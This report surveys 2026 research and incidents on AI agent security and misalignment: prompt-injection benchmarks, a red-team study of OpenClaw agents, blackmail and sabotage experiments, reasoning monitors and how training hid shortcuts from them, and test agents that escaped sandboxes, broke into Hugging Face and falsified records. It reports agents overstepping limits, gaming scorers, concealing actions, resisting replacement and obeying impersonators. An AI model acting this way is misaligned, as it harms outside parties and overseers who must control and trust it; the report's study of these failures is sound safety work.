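The test included no models from OpenAI or Anthropic, and the Gemini models ran without the defences Google normally adds. The table therefore shows how well models without such defences resist an unusually persistent attacker.

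The attackers in the table ran on Gemini 4 Argon. When they ran on any of the three weaker Gemini models instead, Argon resisted them in all 100 scenarios for 150 tries. A perfect score, including Opus 5's zero, therefore depends on the attacker, and attackers will improve as the models they run on improve.

Attack success rates also depend on the attacker's goal. *On Task, Off Track* (2026) compared standard attacks with ones whose goal is close to the user's own task. For example, a travel site might try to change the date of a booking instead of stealing a password. On AgentDojo, a common set of simulated tasks, standard attacks succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol within three tries in 2.3% of cases, compared with 32.4% for attacks with closer goals. For Claude Opus 5, the rate rose from 1.5% to 7.5%. This is worrying because a slightly wrong booking is also harder for a user to notice.

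There is also no reliable ranking of models. *Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) reports 945 contests in which the attacker could respond to the agent over several turns, and 11.4% of the attacks succeeded. In a follow-up with 60 contests per model on each task, Claude Opus 4.6 revealed a secret in 38 contests and Gemini 2.5 Pro in 12. The order reversed on a task that tested resistance to invented authority, where Opus never failed and Gemini failed 47 times. Newer models aren't always safer either. In *INFUSE* (2026), attacks succeeded in 26.3% of runs against GPT-5 but only 8.4% against the smaller GPT-5-Nano.

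### Two weeks in a live laboratory

Benchmarks fix in advance what an attacker can do. Shapira and colleagues instead set up six agents with OpenClaw, gave them e-mail accounts, long-term memory and unrestricted command-line access, and connected them to the chat service Discord. Four ran on Kimi K2.5 and two on Claude Opus 4.6. Each agent had an owner. For two weeks, twenty AI researchers tried to make the agents misbehave, mostly by talking to them.

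The study presents eleven cases. Nine are failures under pressure from a person, including one that occurred after the two weeks. In another, a model provider's service cut off replies on politically sensitive subjects, and in the last, one agent taught another to download research papers.

Several failures occurred because agents obeyed the wrong person. A researcher who was not one agent's owner claimed to be in a hurry and got it to list 124 e-mail records, then hand over the text of nine messages unrelated to him. Another agent refused to reveal a Social Security number but disclosed it when asked for the whole e-mail that contained it.

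Impersonating an agent's owner worked in one Discord channel after failing in another. When a researcher changed his display name to the owner's, the agent detected that the account's ID was different and refused to help. He then opened a new private channel, where the agent had no record of the earlier conversation and accepted him as the owner. On his instructions, it deleted its memory and configuration files and gave him administrative access.

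In other cases the agent's response was disproportionate. A researcher asked an agent called Ash to delete an e-mail containing a secret. Ash had no tool for deleting e-mail, so it reset its whole local mail setup and lost access to its mail. It reported that the secret was gone, but the message was still in the mailbox on the provider's website.

The agents also resisted some attacks. They refused to forge a sender's address, to edit stored e-mails directly and to pass planted instructions on to other agents, even after more than a dozen variations of one approach. Shapira and colleagues did not record every failed attempt or try to estimate failure rates, so the eleven cases don't show how often agents fail. The software was also at an early stage. On the other hand, each agent had its own virtual machine, whereas OpenClaw on a personal computer can by default reach all of its owner's files,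 so some ordinary users may be more exposed than the laboratory was.

### Failures between agents

Some failures need at least two agents. A researcher persuaded the agent Ash to keep a "constitution" for the Discord server in an online document that the researcher could edit. He later added rules to it, and Ash followed them, removing people from the server and trying to persuade other agents to shut down. Ash also sent the link to another agent without being asked, which gave the researcher a possible way to manipulate that agent too.

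Agents can also mislead each other with no attacker involved in the exchange. One agent read its own messages in a shared channel, mistook them for messages from a second copy of itself, and began to post its source code for comparison. Two others correctly rejected an e-mail claiming that their owner's Discord account had been stolen. But they checked the claim by asking that same account, where a real thief could have reassured them, and then each took the other's agreement as confirmation.

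Contact between agents sometimes helped. One agent warned another that a researcher was probing them both with the same requests, and the second agent became more careful.

Claims about errors spreading from one organisation's agents to another's so far rest mostly on reasoning rather than tests. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, distinguish three settings. A single organisation may control all the agents, several organisations may share a set of rules, or agents may meet on the open internet with nobody in charge. An organisation can stop every agent involved only in the first setting, because in the others it controls only its own. For example, if a hotel's agent misquotes a price and a thousand travellers' agents act on it, the travellers' employers cannot correct the hotel's agent.

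This analysis is plausible, but little evidence supports it. Chu sorted 116 papers by the part of the system they covered and how quickly the attack took effect. Only 6.3% of the resulting entries concerned slow attacks on groups of agents, on the supply of tools and skills, or on governance. The figure is approximate because one person did the sorting.

The laboratory study includes an incident from outside the laboratory. After Ash posted about the deleted e-mail on Moltbook, a social network for agents, an unknown agent put Ash on a public list of "arrests", falsely accusing it of stealing credentials.

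### Defences and what they cost

Least permission means giving an agent only the access that its current job requires. How much this helps depends on the attacker's goal. Every attack in Kurakin and colleagues' test aimed at a tool unrelated to the user's task, so an agent that had only the tools for its task would have resisted them all. Least permission would help less against the competition's attackers, who aimed at actions close to the task. An agent that sorts e-mail has to be able to mark messages as read, and the attacker in the contract example needed only that ability. Neither test varied the agents' permissions, so both conclusions are inferences from the tests' designs. Least permission also makes agents less flexible, because someone has to know in advance what a job will require.

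Isolating an agent reduces the damage from an attack more than it reduces the chance that the attack succeeds. The virtual machines in the laboratory protected the researchers' own computers but not the mailboxes, which the agents needed for their work. Isolation also hindered the agents' work. One agent had no browser on its cloud machine, and a website blocked its download as automated traffic.

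Some indirect evidence suggests that a confined workspace also helps prevent attacks. VentureBeat reports that 200 attempts against Claude Opus 4.6 in a restricted coding environment all failed, while in a graphical interface a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. The two settings differ in more than isolation, so the gap does not measure the effect of isolation alone.

Requiring confirmation only for irreversible actions would rarely interrupt users, since these made up about 0.8% of tool calls in Anthropic's logs. But marking an e-mail as read is reversible, so this rule would have missed the attack in the contract example. Requiring confirmation for every action leads to the approval fatigue that Anthropic has described. The agent also has to ask the right person. Ash asked for confirmation before it reset its mail, but it asked the researcher who wanted the e-mail deleted instead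 of Ash's owner. Neither the competition nor the laboratory study measured how many attacks a confirmation step would stop.

Developers have put more effort into separating trusted from untrusted text, and more test results are available for this defense. One approach is to train the model to make the distinction. In *On Task, Off Track*, only 1.6% of standard attacks on Meta-SecAlign, a model trained this way, succeeded within three tries, but 21.5% of attacks with goals close to the task did.

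Training can also make a model less useful. Reflection, a company that develops open models, reports in *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) that one stage of safety training, which included prompt-injection tasks, raised its model's refusals of harmful requests by 8.3% and lowered its compliance with harmless ones by 10.5%. A later stage recovered most of the lost compliance but reversed about half of the gain in refusals. A model that resists an attack may still fail to complete the user's task. In *INFUSE*, only 8.4% of attacks on Claude Haiku 4.5 succeeded, but the model completed the user's task 52.6% of the time when an attack was present, compared with 75.0% without one.

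Another approach is to add safeguards around the model, such as filters that look for planted instructions. VentureBeat reports that safeguards for Opus 4.6 in a graphical interface lowered the attackers' success rate after 200 attempts from 78.6% to 57.1%. In a separate test of Gemini 3.6 Flash with Google's defences switched on, attacks by Kurakin and colleagues still succeeded in 6 of 80 scenarios within 25 tries.

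Defences that look strong at first have often failed once attackers could adapt to them. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) attacked twelve defences and, according to Kurakin and colleagues, raised the attack success rate from nearly 0% to over 90%.

For this reason, Kurakin and colleagues recommend defences that don't depend on the model alone, as do Dziemian and colleagues. One option is to design the agent so that untrusted text can supply information but can't determine the agent's next step. The agent could then take a price from a hotel page, but the page could not add a step such as opening the user's e-mail. This design makes the agent less able to change its plan in response to what it reads, and that ability is much of the reason for using an agent.

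## Laboratory tests of agents that act against instructions

An agent can also cause harm when nobody is attacking it. One cause is misalignment, which means that a model pursues a goal its developer or user did not intend. For example, an agent is misaligned if it knowingly exceeds the €900 limit because a finished booking counts as success. Misreading a date and booking the wrong night is a mistake rather than misalignment, because the agent was still pursuing the intended goal.

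### How training can reward the wrong behaviour

Developers train agents partly by reinforcement learning. The model attempts many tasks, a program or another model scores each attempt, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The score only approximates what the developer wants. If a coding task counts as finished when the code passes its tests, the model can score equally well by fixing the code or by altering the tests. Altering the tests is an example of what researchers call reward hacking.

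Finished models do similar things. *You cannot allow an AI to break the law* (Ward, 2026) describes an experiment in which Palisade Research told models to win a chess game against Stockfish, an engine they could not beat. OpenAI's o3 never won fairly and hacked the game's environment in 88% of its runs. The earlier o1-preview tried to hack it in 36% of 123 runs.

Penalising rule-breaking helps only if the penalty is large enough and the monitor good enough. Baum (2026), in *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning*, analyses training in which an agent gains reward for completing a mission and loses some when an imperfect monitor detects a violation. In a simple version, breaking the rule pays when

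(*s*ᵥ − *s*ᵣ) × *R* > *d* × *P*

where *s*ᵥ and *s*ᵣ are the chances of success when the agent violates and respects the rule, *R* is the reward, *d* is the chance of detection and *P* is the penalty. Suppose a booking agent succeeds 60% of the time within its budget and 95% of the time if it ignores the budget, with a reward of 1 and a penalty of 3. If the monitor catches one violation in ten, overspending gains 0.35 on average and costs 0.30, so training favours it. If the monitor catches one in five, the cost rises to 0.60 and obeying pays.

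But the agent can also earn more by learning to evade the monitor, which lowers *d*. Baum therefore argues that more training can make an agent less safe by teaching it to treat safety rules as obstacles instead of as evidence of what people want. Because this argument is about incentives, it can't show how often real training goes wrong.

Hubinger (2025) and other researchers at Anthropic and Redwood Research found that reward hacking can lead to worse behaviour. They taught a model about reward-hacking strategies and then trained it on coding tasks from Anthropic's own training. The model learned to hack, as expected, but it also cooperated with malicious actors and, when used with Claude Code, attempted sabotage, including in the study's own code. Because the researchers deliberately supplied the hacking strategies, the result shows that this behaviour is possible but not that it is typical.

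These habits matter more when a model can act, because it can use its permissions to take shortcuts. For example, o3 could cheat at chess only because it could change the game's environment.

### Blackmail at a fictional company

Anthropic's best-known experiments on misalignment put models in charge of e-mail at a fictional company. The messages a model read showed that the company would soon replace it and that the engineer responsible was having an affair. According to heise online's *Anthropic finds answer*, the models could send messages without human approval.

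*Leading AI models show up to 96% blackmail rate* (Nolan, 2025) reports that Anthropic tested 16 models from several developers. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash used blackmail in 96% of runs, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta in 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%. Other scenarios gave the model a goal that conflicted with the company's plans. In the most extreme scenario, where the model faced both replacement and a conflict of goals, most models canceled an emergency alert and let an executive die.

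Anthropic acknowledged that it had forced the models to choose between failure and harm, and called the emergency scenario "extremely contrived". The 96% figure is therefore not an estimate of how often an office agent would blackmail someone.

Anthropic's *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), published a year later, attributes the behavior mainly to gaps in safety training, which had consisted almost entirely of chats without tools. It suggests that in an unfamiliar situation, the model fell back on what it had learned from its original training text, including science fiction about AIs that misbehave. In one test, the model misbehaved more when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. Training on stories about well-behaved AIs reduced misalignment, even though the stories weren't about blackmail.

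Kutasov and colleagues doubt that reward training caused the blackmail, because alignment kept improving during later reinforcement learning. Baum could still be right, since blackmail in a story-like scenario and cheating on a scored task may have different causes. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a way to measure which training pressures make a trait more common, which could help settle such disputes.

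Attempts to fix the problem also show that a good test score can be misleading. Training Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples of an assistant resisting similar temptations lowered its misalignment rate only from 22% to 15%. When the examples also gave ethical reasons, the rate fell to about 3%, and adding more of these examples lowered it to about 1%. Training on chats in which Claude advised users about their own ethical dilemmas produced the same improvement with 1/28 as much text.

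Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on scenarios like the test, and the model's blackmail rate was near zero. But in situations very different from those scenarios, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5. A company could therefore train an agent to pass a known test without making it much safer in other situations.

### What newer models do

*Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) looked for new failures in newer models. An auditing agent simulated each workplace, and a GPT-5.5 judge classified 20 runs per model.

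In one scenario, an agent working on a fictional AI research project had objected to an experiment on welfare grounds, but the project lead overruled it. In the run that Lynch and colleagues describe most fully, Gemini 3.1 Pro replaced the experiment's key data with zeros so that the training would run normally but have no effect. It then reported success, and admitted the change only when the lead asked whether the summary had left anything out.

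Gemini 3.1 Pro intervened without permission in 19 of 20 runs and hid the intervention in 11 of them. Kimi K2.6 hid an intervention once, and the other ten models never did. But many of them intervened openly, including Claude Opus 4.6 in 13 runs and GPT-5.5 in 7. An agent that tells its team it has blocked an experiment is still disobeying, but the team can then reverse the decision.

A different scenario tested whether an agent would help its user commit fraud. A founder who was closing his company asked the agent to clean up records that showed a suspicious $35,000 payment to himself. DeepSeek V4 tampered with the records in all 20 runs, GPT-5.5 in 13 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in none. In another run, GPT-5.5 instead sent information from the founder's laptop to a lawyer and warned the investors after he had told it to stop. OpenAI's rules for its models say they should refuse to help in such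 a case, because an agent that reports its user may be wrong about him.

Models can also be unreliable supervisors of other models. Lynch and colleagues gave models transcripts in which an AI had clearly refused its operator's instructions on ethical grounds, and asked them to judge whether the AI had complied. When told that a "non-compliant" label would help train such refusals away, Claude Mythos Preview gave the wrong label in 85.6% of calls. Reversing the stated consequence reduced the error rate to 16.7%. Using a stricter definition of compliance with the original prompt reduced it from 85.6% to 6.7%, mostly because the model now declined to give a label.

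Models from other developers made far fewer errors, but every transcript showed Claude refusing to help with surveillance or with distressing experiments on AIs. The other models might skew their labels on different issues.

Lynch and colleagues caution against ranking models by these results, because they developed each scenario by testing it on particular models. Cawley (2026), in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, reports a finding that the newest OpenAI and Anthropic models are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks.

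### Toxic proactivity

In *From Helpfulness to Toxic Proactivity*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied agents that break ethical rules to stay useful. The researchers, from Beijing University of Posts and Telecommunications, China Mobile and Nanyang Technological University, tested ten models in 16 scenarios from coding, healthcare, cybersecurity and finance. Half the scenarios threatened the agent's continued operation, and half made it choose between loyalty to someone's interests and a wider duty. In one finance scenario, an agent could disguise high-risk investments as "hypothetical studies".

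Each model went through every scenario 25 times, for 400 runs per model. It had six tools, three acceptable and three harmful, and one tool of each kind ended the run. A run counted as misaligned if the model ended it with the harmful tool. Misalignment rates ranged from 22% to 98%, and eight of the ten models exceeded 65%. The GPT-5 models had the lowest rates. Reasoning versions of DeepSeek and Qwen took deceptive preparatory steps less often than the standard versions, but committed the violation without such steps in around 80% of runs.

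An agent that chose tools at random would end on the harmful one about half the time, so 65% is less extreme than it sounds, while 98% shows a strong preference. The scenarios came from Gemini 3 Flash, which also simulated the environment and had the highest misalignment rate. Wang and colleagues used high stakes, explicit goals and no ethical or accountability constraints to bring out misalignment, then varied these conditions.

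| Condition | Misalignment rate |
|---|---|
| Baseline | 70.3% |
| Goal implied instead of stated | 44.2% |
| Agent told that it is responsible for the outcome | 57.6% |
| Environment firmly rejects violations | 64.1% |
| Agent told that the user is responsible | 76.9% |
| Low stakes, such as minor fines | 88.2% |
| Environment gives only minor warnings | 98.7% |
| Agent told to maximise overall benefit | 98.7% |

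The effect of low stakes is worrying because most office work has low stakes. The table also suggests that prompt wording can help but isn't enough, since the rate was still 44.2% in the best condition.

### Reading an agent's reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and a person or another model can read it for signs of misalignment. Reading Gemini's reasoning could have exposed the sabotaged experiment, because it included the words "The key, then, is to intervene subtly."

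Training can remove such evidence without removing the behaviour. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which Google accidentally applied a penalty for shortcuts to a model's written reasoning. Open discussion of shortcuts fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. The model could avoid the penalty by taking a shortcut and leaving it out of its reasoning.

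A passage from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), gives more detail. The run was small and not part of any production model. Signs of reward hacking in the model's solutions rose by 26%. If hacking itself rose by that much, silent hacking roughly quadrupled. In a comparable run where the penalty was no longer based on the reasoning, discussion of hacking stayed about constant, so the penalty probably caused the change.

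Google gives this as an example of why it doesn't penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. A supervisor who sees a written plan to cheat has good reason to intervene, but reasoning that doesn't mention cheating is weak evidence of good behaviour. Reading the reasoning is still useful, though how useful depends on the model. This one mentioned nearly two thirds of its shortcuts even at the end of the run. Cheng notes that Gemini 3.1 Pro is unusually good at controlling what it writes in its reasoning, and that the benchmark that revealed this did not exist when Google released the model.

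Dragan and Popa also report that Gemini 4 Argon did not sabotage safety monitoring in tests designed to elicit sabotage, though in rare cases during training it tried to game its grading. The test result is reassuring because monitoring is of little use if the agent can disable it. But even working monitoring may miss a shortcut that the agent never mentions, so supervisors also need to check the agent's actions and their results.

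A developer could make a stronger case by showing that a model can't deceive its supervisors. *Evaluating frontier models for stealth and situational awareness*, a paper from Google DeepMind, proposes tests of whether a model can work out its circumstances and get around oversight. A model that fails these tests very likely can't scheme successfully. If a model passes, the developer can no longer make that argument and has to rely more on evidence that the model doesn't tend to scheme.

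### Are the scenarios too contrived?

Critics object that these experiments force models into situations that rarely arise, and that models may notice they are being tested. Anthropic's own research partly supports these objections. Kutasov and colleagues think Claude treated the blackmail prompt as the start of a dramatic story, in which case it may have been playing a part.

A model that suspects it is being tested might behave better than it otherwise would, or it might play along with the plot, so the results could be distorted in either direction. In the sabotage scenario, Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote that it might be in an evaluation in 12 of 20 runs. It covertly sabotaged the experiment in 7 of those 12 runs and in 4 of the other 8, a difference too small to support either view. Lynch and colleagues chose their main examples from runs in which the model did not write that it suspected a test,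 but they concede that it could have suspected one anyway.

Testers reply that their scenarios are meant to find failures before agents get more authority, not to measure how common those failures are. *Is Gemini 3 Scheming in the Wild?* describes a failure in a more ordinary setting, where nobody had attacked the agent or threatened to replace it. The agent, which came from an official Google tutorial and ran on Gemini 3, received an unexpected response from a tool. It recognised in its reasoning that a rule applied and that it could safely refuse, then broke the rule and hid this from the user.

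Incidents outside simulations weaken the objection further. Lynch and colleagues cite an OpenClaw agent that published a personal attack on a volunteer software maintainer after he rejected its code. Ward notes that by summer 2026, models under test at several AI companies had also reached real companies' systems. Although these incidents don't make the laboratory percentages valid for everyday use, they show that agents can act against people's intentions outside fictional scenarios, and that an agent can do harm even when it believes it is being tested.

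### Mistakes, overreach and concealment

Suppose the Lisbon agent spends €970. It may have added the prices wrongly. It may have correctly calculated that the total was too high but gone ahead because it prioritized finishing the job. Or it may have calculated that the total was too high, paid anyway and told the user that the trip cost €880. Each case needs a different remedy, although the bank statement would be the same.

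An agent that overspends because it can't add needs a calculator or a better model, and a clearer statement of the budget won't help much. Concordia AI (2026), in *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*, summarises tests by a team at Fudan University in which weaker agents caused harm through incompetence, while stronger ones disguised misaligned actions as legitimate behaviour. Better models may therefore reduce harm from incompetence while making misaligned actions harder to detect.

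An over-eager agent needs limits it can't override, such as a card that declines payments above €900, and an acceptable way to fail. When Lynch and colleagues added an option to decline in the labelling experiment, Mythos Preview's rate of wrong labels fell from 85.6% to 4.4% under the original definition of compliance. A booking agent could likewise have the option to report that no trip fits the budget.

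To detect concealment, a supervisor needs records the agent can't edit and checks that don't rely on the agent's own account. The user could compare the bank statement with the agent's closing message. In the sabotaged experiment, the software loaded the agent's file without checking that it matched the approved one. That check would have caught the substitution even if Gemini had written nothing about it.

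## Case reports: agents under test that broke into real systems

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability got out of their sandbox and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Nobody had told them to. By the end of September, Anthropic, Meta and Google had each confirmed that their models had entered real organisations' systems during tests. Unlike the laboratory scenarios, these incidents harmed outsiders.

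### How OpenAI's agents reached Hugging Face

The test, ExploitGym, gives an agent a program with a known flaw, and the agent must produce a working attack on it. The agent proves success by retrieving a hidden string of text, called a flag. To measure the most its models could do, OpenAI ran them without the filters that block hacking in its products. According to OpenAI's technical report, an internal research model trained for persistence and teamwork did most of the damage. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells, played a smaller part.

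The sandbox had no direct internet connection, but agents could install software packages from an internal OpenAI service that could reach the internet. In May, during training, an agent that needed a missing file left a note in the service asking other agents for it. Other agents found such notes and added their own, turning the service into a message board that OpenAI had not planned. By 26 May, agents had used a flaw in the service to get online.

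OpenAI had several chances to stop this. In late May, an internal team noticed message-board activity and forbidden internet access, but the leaders who handled a security incident in July didn't know how significant this was. Responders traced a 27 June monitoring alert to an ExploitGym run, and on-call staff advised that the run could continue. On 4 July, the agents' heavy use crashed the service, and responders found that agents had gained administrator access to it. OpenAI rebuilt the service, blocked the route they had used and resumed testing on 7 July, but the agents were back on the internet in less than two days.

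On 10 July, an agent found 14 Hugging Face credentials that were already exposed on the internet and posted them to a new message board. Over the next three days, agents used these and unknown flaws in Hugging Face's systems to run their own commands on 41 of its servers, copy some private data and download four private code repositories. They also used other people's accounts. OpenAI (2026) counted four such accounts, on four outside services. Fortune (2026) confirmed that one of the companies involved was Modal Labs, a cloud provider. The agents had taken over a customer's application hosted there, but Modal said its own platform was not compromised.

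Much of this activity came from tasks that may have had no solution. None of OpenAI's models had solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), written with a researcher from Redwood Research, explains why the agents continued. Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce the flag for any task without solving it. But they had read the published paper on the test and concluded that the scorer would also check how they got the flag. METR says they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, whereas OpenAI first said they wanted the solutions. OpenAI's version of the scorer didn't check how they got the flag, so the break-in could not have improved their scores.

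METR counted about 1,200 agents on the message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. One agent assigned hundreds of tasks to the others.

### Doubts and altered records

Some of the agents recognised in their written reasoning that they might lack authorisation. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) quotes one that described attacking an outside company with a leaked credential and added, "This is arguably unauthorized." It continued because of the goal. Another agent paused over the same question until a third posted "GO" on the message board. The paused agent treated this as authorisation, although the third agent had no authority to give it. Other agents read the board and refused to take part.

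Agents also tried to hide what they had done by looking for ways to edit or fake their own records so that the scorer would accept their flags. METR found small falsifications in roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it saw affected the logs its graders and monitors rely on, and that it saw little sign of attempts to deceive human reviewers. Even if the target was only a scoring program, an agent that can falsify its record makes that record less useful to a human investigator.

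### Detection and disclosure

Hugging Face noticed the intrusion before OpenAI did. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that a language model that sorts security signals helped flag the attack. The company closed the flaws, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced the stolen credentials. It found no tampering with the public models and datasets on its site. When it tried to analyse the attack with commercial AI models, their safeguards blocked the requests because they contained attack code, so it ran an open Chinese model, GLM-5.2, on its own computers instead. It reported the attack to law enforcement and published its disclosure on 16 July without knowing whose agents were responsible.

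The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data. OpenAI's own alert came on 19 July, after the agents had turned back to its internal network. They gained full control of a research cluster there the same day. While investigating, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored elsewhere. Hugging Face had already replaced two of these credentials during its own response, and this overlap connected the two cases. On 20 July, OpenAI informed Hugging Face and blocked the test from running, and on 21 July it told the public. It published its full report on 26 August, the same day as METR's.

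OpenAI had software that scans models' reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, but had not used it on these tests. OpenAI says the current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. That is plausible because the agents wrote openly about what they were doing. However, OpenAI improved its monitoring after studying this incident, and the next group of agents may behave differently.

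### Four incidents at Anthropic

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search its own records. On 30 July 2026, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* reported three break-ins. By 9 September, Anthropic had disclosed a fourth, from January, along with a longer analysis of the first three. All four occurred in "capture-the-flag" exercises, in which a model has to break into a fictional organisation's computer and retrieve a flag. Irregular, an outside company, built the exercises. A misunderstanding between the two companies left the machines connected to the internet, so the models could reach it without breaking out of the test environment.

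| Model | What it had been told | Evidence that the systems were real | Concealment | Who was affected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents | To attack a specified test program | Some wrote that they were attacking an outside company | Some falsified records to fool the scorer | Hugging Face, a Modal customer, other account holders and OpenAI |
| Claude Mythos 5 | That it was in a simulation without internet access | Strong, but it explained the evidence away | None found | 15 systems that installed its malicious software, and a security company whose database it entered |
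| Claude Opus 4.7 | The same | It wrote that the target was real, but assumed it was part of the exercise | None found | A company with nearly the same name as the fictional target |
| Anthropic's internal research model | The same | It tested whether the internet was real and drew the wrong conclusion | None found | Unrelated organisations on the same network as its target |
| An early Claude Opus 4.6 | The same | It rarely considered that the machines might be unrelated to the exercise | None found | An outside party, including one person whose information it read |

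Anthropic at first said these incidents were closer to an operational failure than to misalignment, because the models had been told something false and appeared to believe it. In September, it withdrew much of that defence, conceding that it should not have made strong claims about what Claude believed based only on what Claude wrote.

The case of Mythos 5 was the main reason. The model planned to publish a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry for Python software. Early on, it noted that doing this on the real internet would be an attack and "NOT okay", then decided that it was in a simulation. It even looked for cryptocurrency to pay for a phone number, which it needed to open an e-mail account.

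Anthropic later showed each piece of evidence from the run in isolation to separate copies of Mythos 5, which judged that 79% of it came from real systems. In the original run, the model had clearly made that judgment for only about 1% of its actions. Anthropic also replayed the run from just before the model committed to its plan. When Anthropic added signs that the internet was real, the share of replays in which the model acknowledged this possibility rose from about 11% to 88%, but it went ahead about as often as before. It stopped uploading the package by its original route only when told unambiguously that it was on the live internet.

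Opus 4.7's behavior depended more on whether access was permitted. It acted against the real company's website in about 69% of replays. Adding a notice that access was not permitted lowered this to 23%, and nearly all of the remaining activity was reading rather than changing anything. A direct prohibition from the operator lowered the rate to zero. None of the original prompts had said which systems were off limits.

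Two of the models had no good way to end the task. The early Opus 4.6 accidentally cut itself off from its target and tried eight times to give up, but the command for giving up did not work. The research model lost its target when the exercise shut down the target machine after 24 hours. It later recognised that it had broken into a real company and stopped. Anthropic first presented this as an encouraging sign, but the model stopped in only 5.5% of replays from that point. When Anthropic instead replayed the moment the model lost its target and gave it a working way to end the task without penalty, it gave up every time.

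Meta and Google have confirmed similar incidents, so the problem extends beyond OpenAI and Anthropic. CNN (2026) reported Meta's case in *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing*, and The Indian Express (2026) reported Google's in *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI*. The table compares only OpenAI and Anthropic, which have described in detail what their models were told and how they reasoned.

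Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions that Mythos 5 also took unauthorised actions on the internet while the UK's AI Security Institute was testing it. The institute had deliberately given it internet access, so this case, unlike the earlier ones, was not caused by a poorly sealed sandbox.

### How much a few cases can establish

These incidents show that agents can break into real companies without anyone directing them to, but not how often this happens. Anthropic's first search found six harmful runs among 141,006, or about one in 23,500. But that search missed the fourth incident, and nobody has published how many of the runs had both an open internet connection and a broken task. A later automated scan of about 481 million transcripts found no further cases as severe, which is reassuring about Anthropic's other tests and training, within the limits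 of an automated scan.

It is even harder to calculate a rate from OpenAI's case. The company had launched tens of thousands of agents, so the 700 attackers were a small minority. They were also reading one another's messages, so their attacks are closer to one incident than to 700. Nobody has published an industry-wide count of comparable tests in which nothing went wrong. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR has documented 44 cases of agents acting against their users' intentions, escaping test environments or faking results. These cases show that the incidents are not isolated, but a rate can't be calculated from a list of failures alone.

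The companies involved wrote most of the evidence. METR's investigation is the main exception, and it was limited. Three researchers spent six days at OpenAI and relied heavily on AI tools, which they call "often-unreliable", to read transcripts that were too long for them to read themselves. They did not examine the earlier events in training or how OpenAI had handled the warnings. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report, though METR says that, apart from what the report notes, OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions. METR took no payment but accepted about $400,000 in computing credits. It also acknowledges that fear of discouraging other companies from inviting investigators influenced how it drafted and edited the report. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, noted that OpenAI still had not disclosed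 everything.

The tests asked models to hack, with the usual safeguards switched off. Anthropic considers break-ins like these unlikely in ordinary use. An agent booking a trip isn't told to break into anything, though it may well be given an impossible task and find an exposed password.

### Misalignment or corporate misconduct

The UN General Assembly set up the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, a group of 40 experts, to assess the evidence on AI. The panel devoted its first thematic brief to the OpenAI incident. In the accompanying statement, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together* (2026), co-chair Yoshua Bengio names three conditions that researchers had long warned about: a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it and an environment that allows it. All three were present at OpenAI. The agents tried to get a passing score by cheating, they could find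 unknown flaws in two companies' systems, and their sandbox had a way out that nobody was watching closely enough.

The panel accepts that companies overlooked basic security, but it worries more that training can produce agents that knowingly break safety instructions and hide it. If so, a better sandbox removes only one of the three conditions, and more capable agents may escape the better sandbox too. For example, the rebuilt package service failed within two days.

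Evidence suggests that training contributed. OpenAI found that probing of off-limits infrastructure increased during one of the research model's training runs, and that training sometimes rewarded it. Anthropic tested this by training a model on 80 tasks where it could cheat. In simulations, the trained model broke out of its sandbox and attacked outside systems. Before this training, the model did not misbehave to the same degree.

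Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026), in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, reply that the technology did what its makers built it to do. If a company gives an agent a fixed goal, removes the legitimate ways to reach it and leaves the rules weak, a harmful shortcut is the logical result. They say that calling this misalignment shifts blame from the company to the software and makes ordinary negligence look like a scientific mystery. It also makes the models seem more powerful, which helps to sell them. They argue that liability for corporate misconduct is already sufficient grounds for action and doesn't depend on contested predictions of catastrophe.

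Most of the incidents would probably not have happened without failures in how the tests were set up and supervised. OpenAI set tasks that may have been impossible, let a run continue after an alert and left its monitors off. Anthropic admits that it had largely relied on a single layer of defence. Its models were given no stated boundaries, and the exit provided to one of them did not work.

But the models themselves also matter, because agents in the same environment behaved differently. Some of OpenAI's agents refused to join the attack. When Anthropic recreated the conditions of its incidents in simulation, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. The companies are still responsible for these differences, since they chose how to train the models.

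Tucker and colleagues also object to treating an agent's written reasoning as a report from a humanlike mind, and Anthropic's retreat over Mythos 5 supports their objection. But the replays don't depend on the model's written reasoning being accurate. They change what the model reads and count what it does, so the results would be just as worrying if the model had no beliefs.

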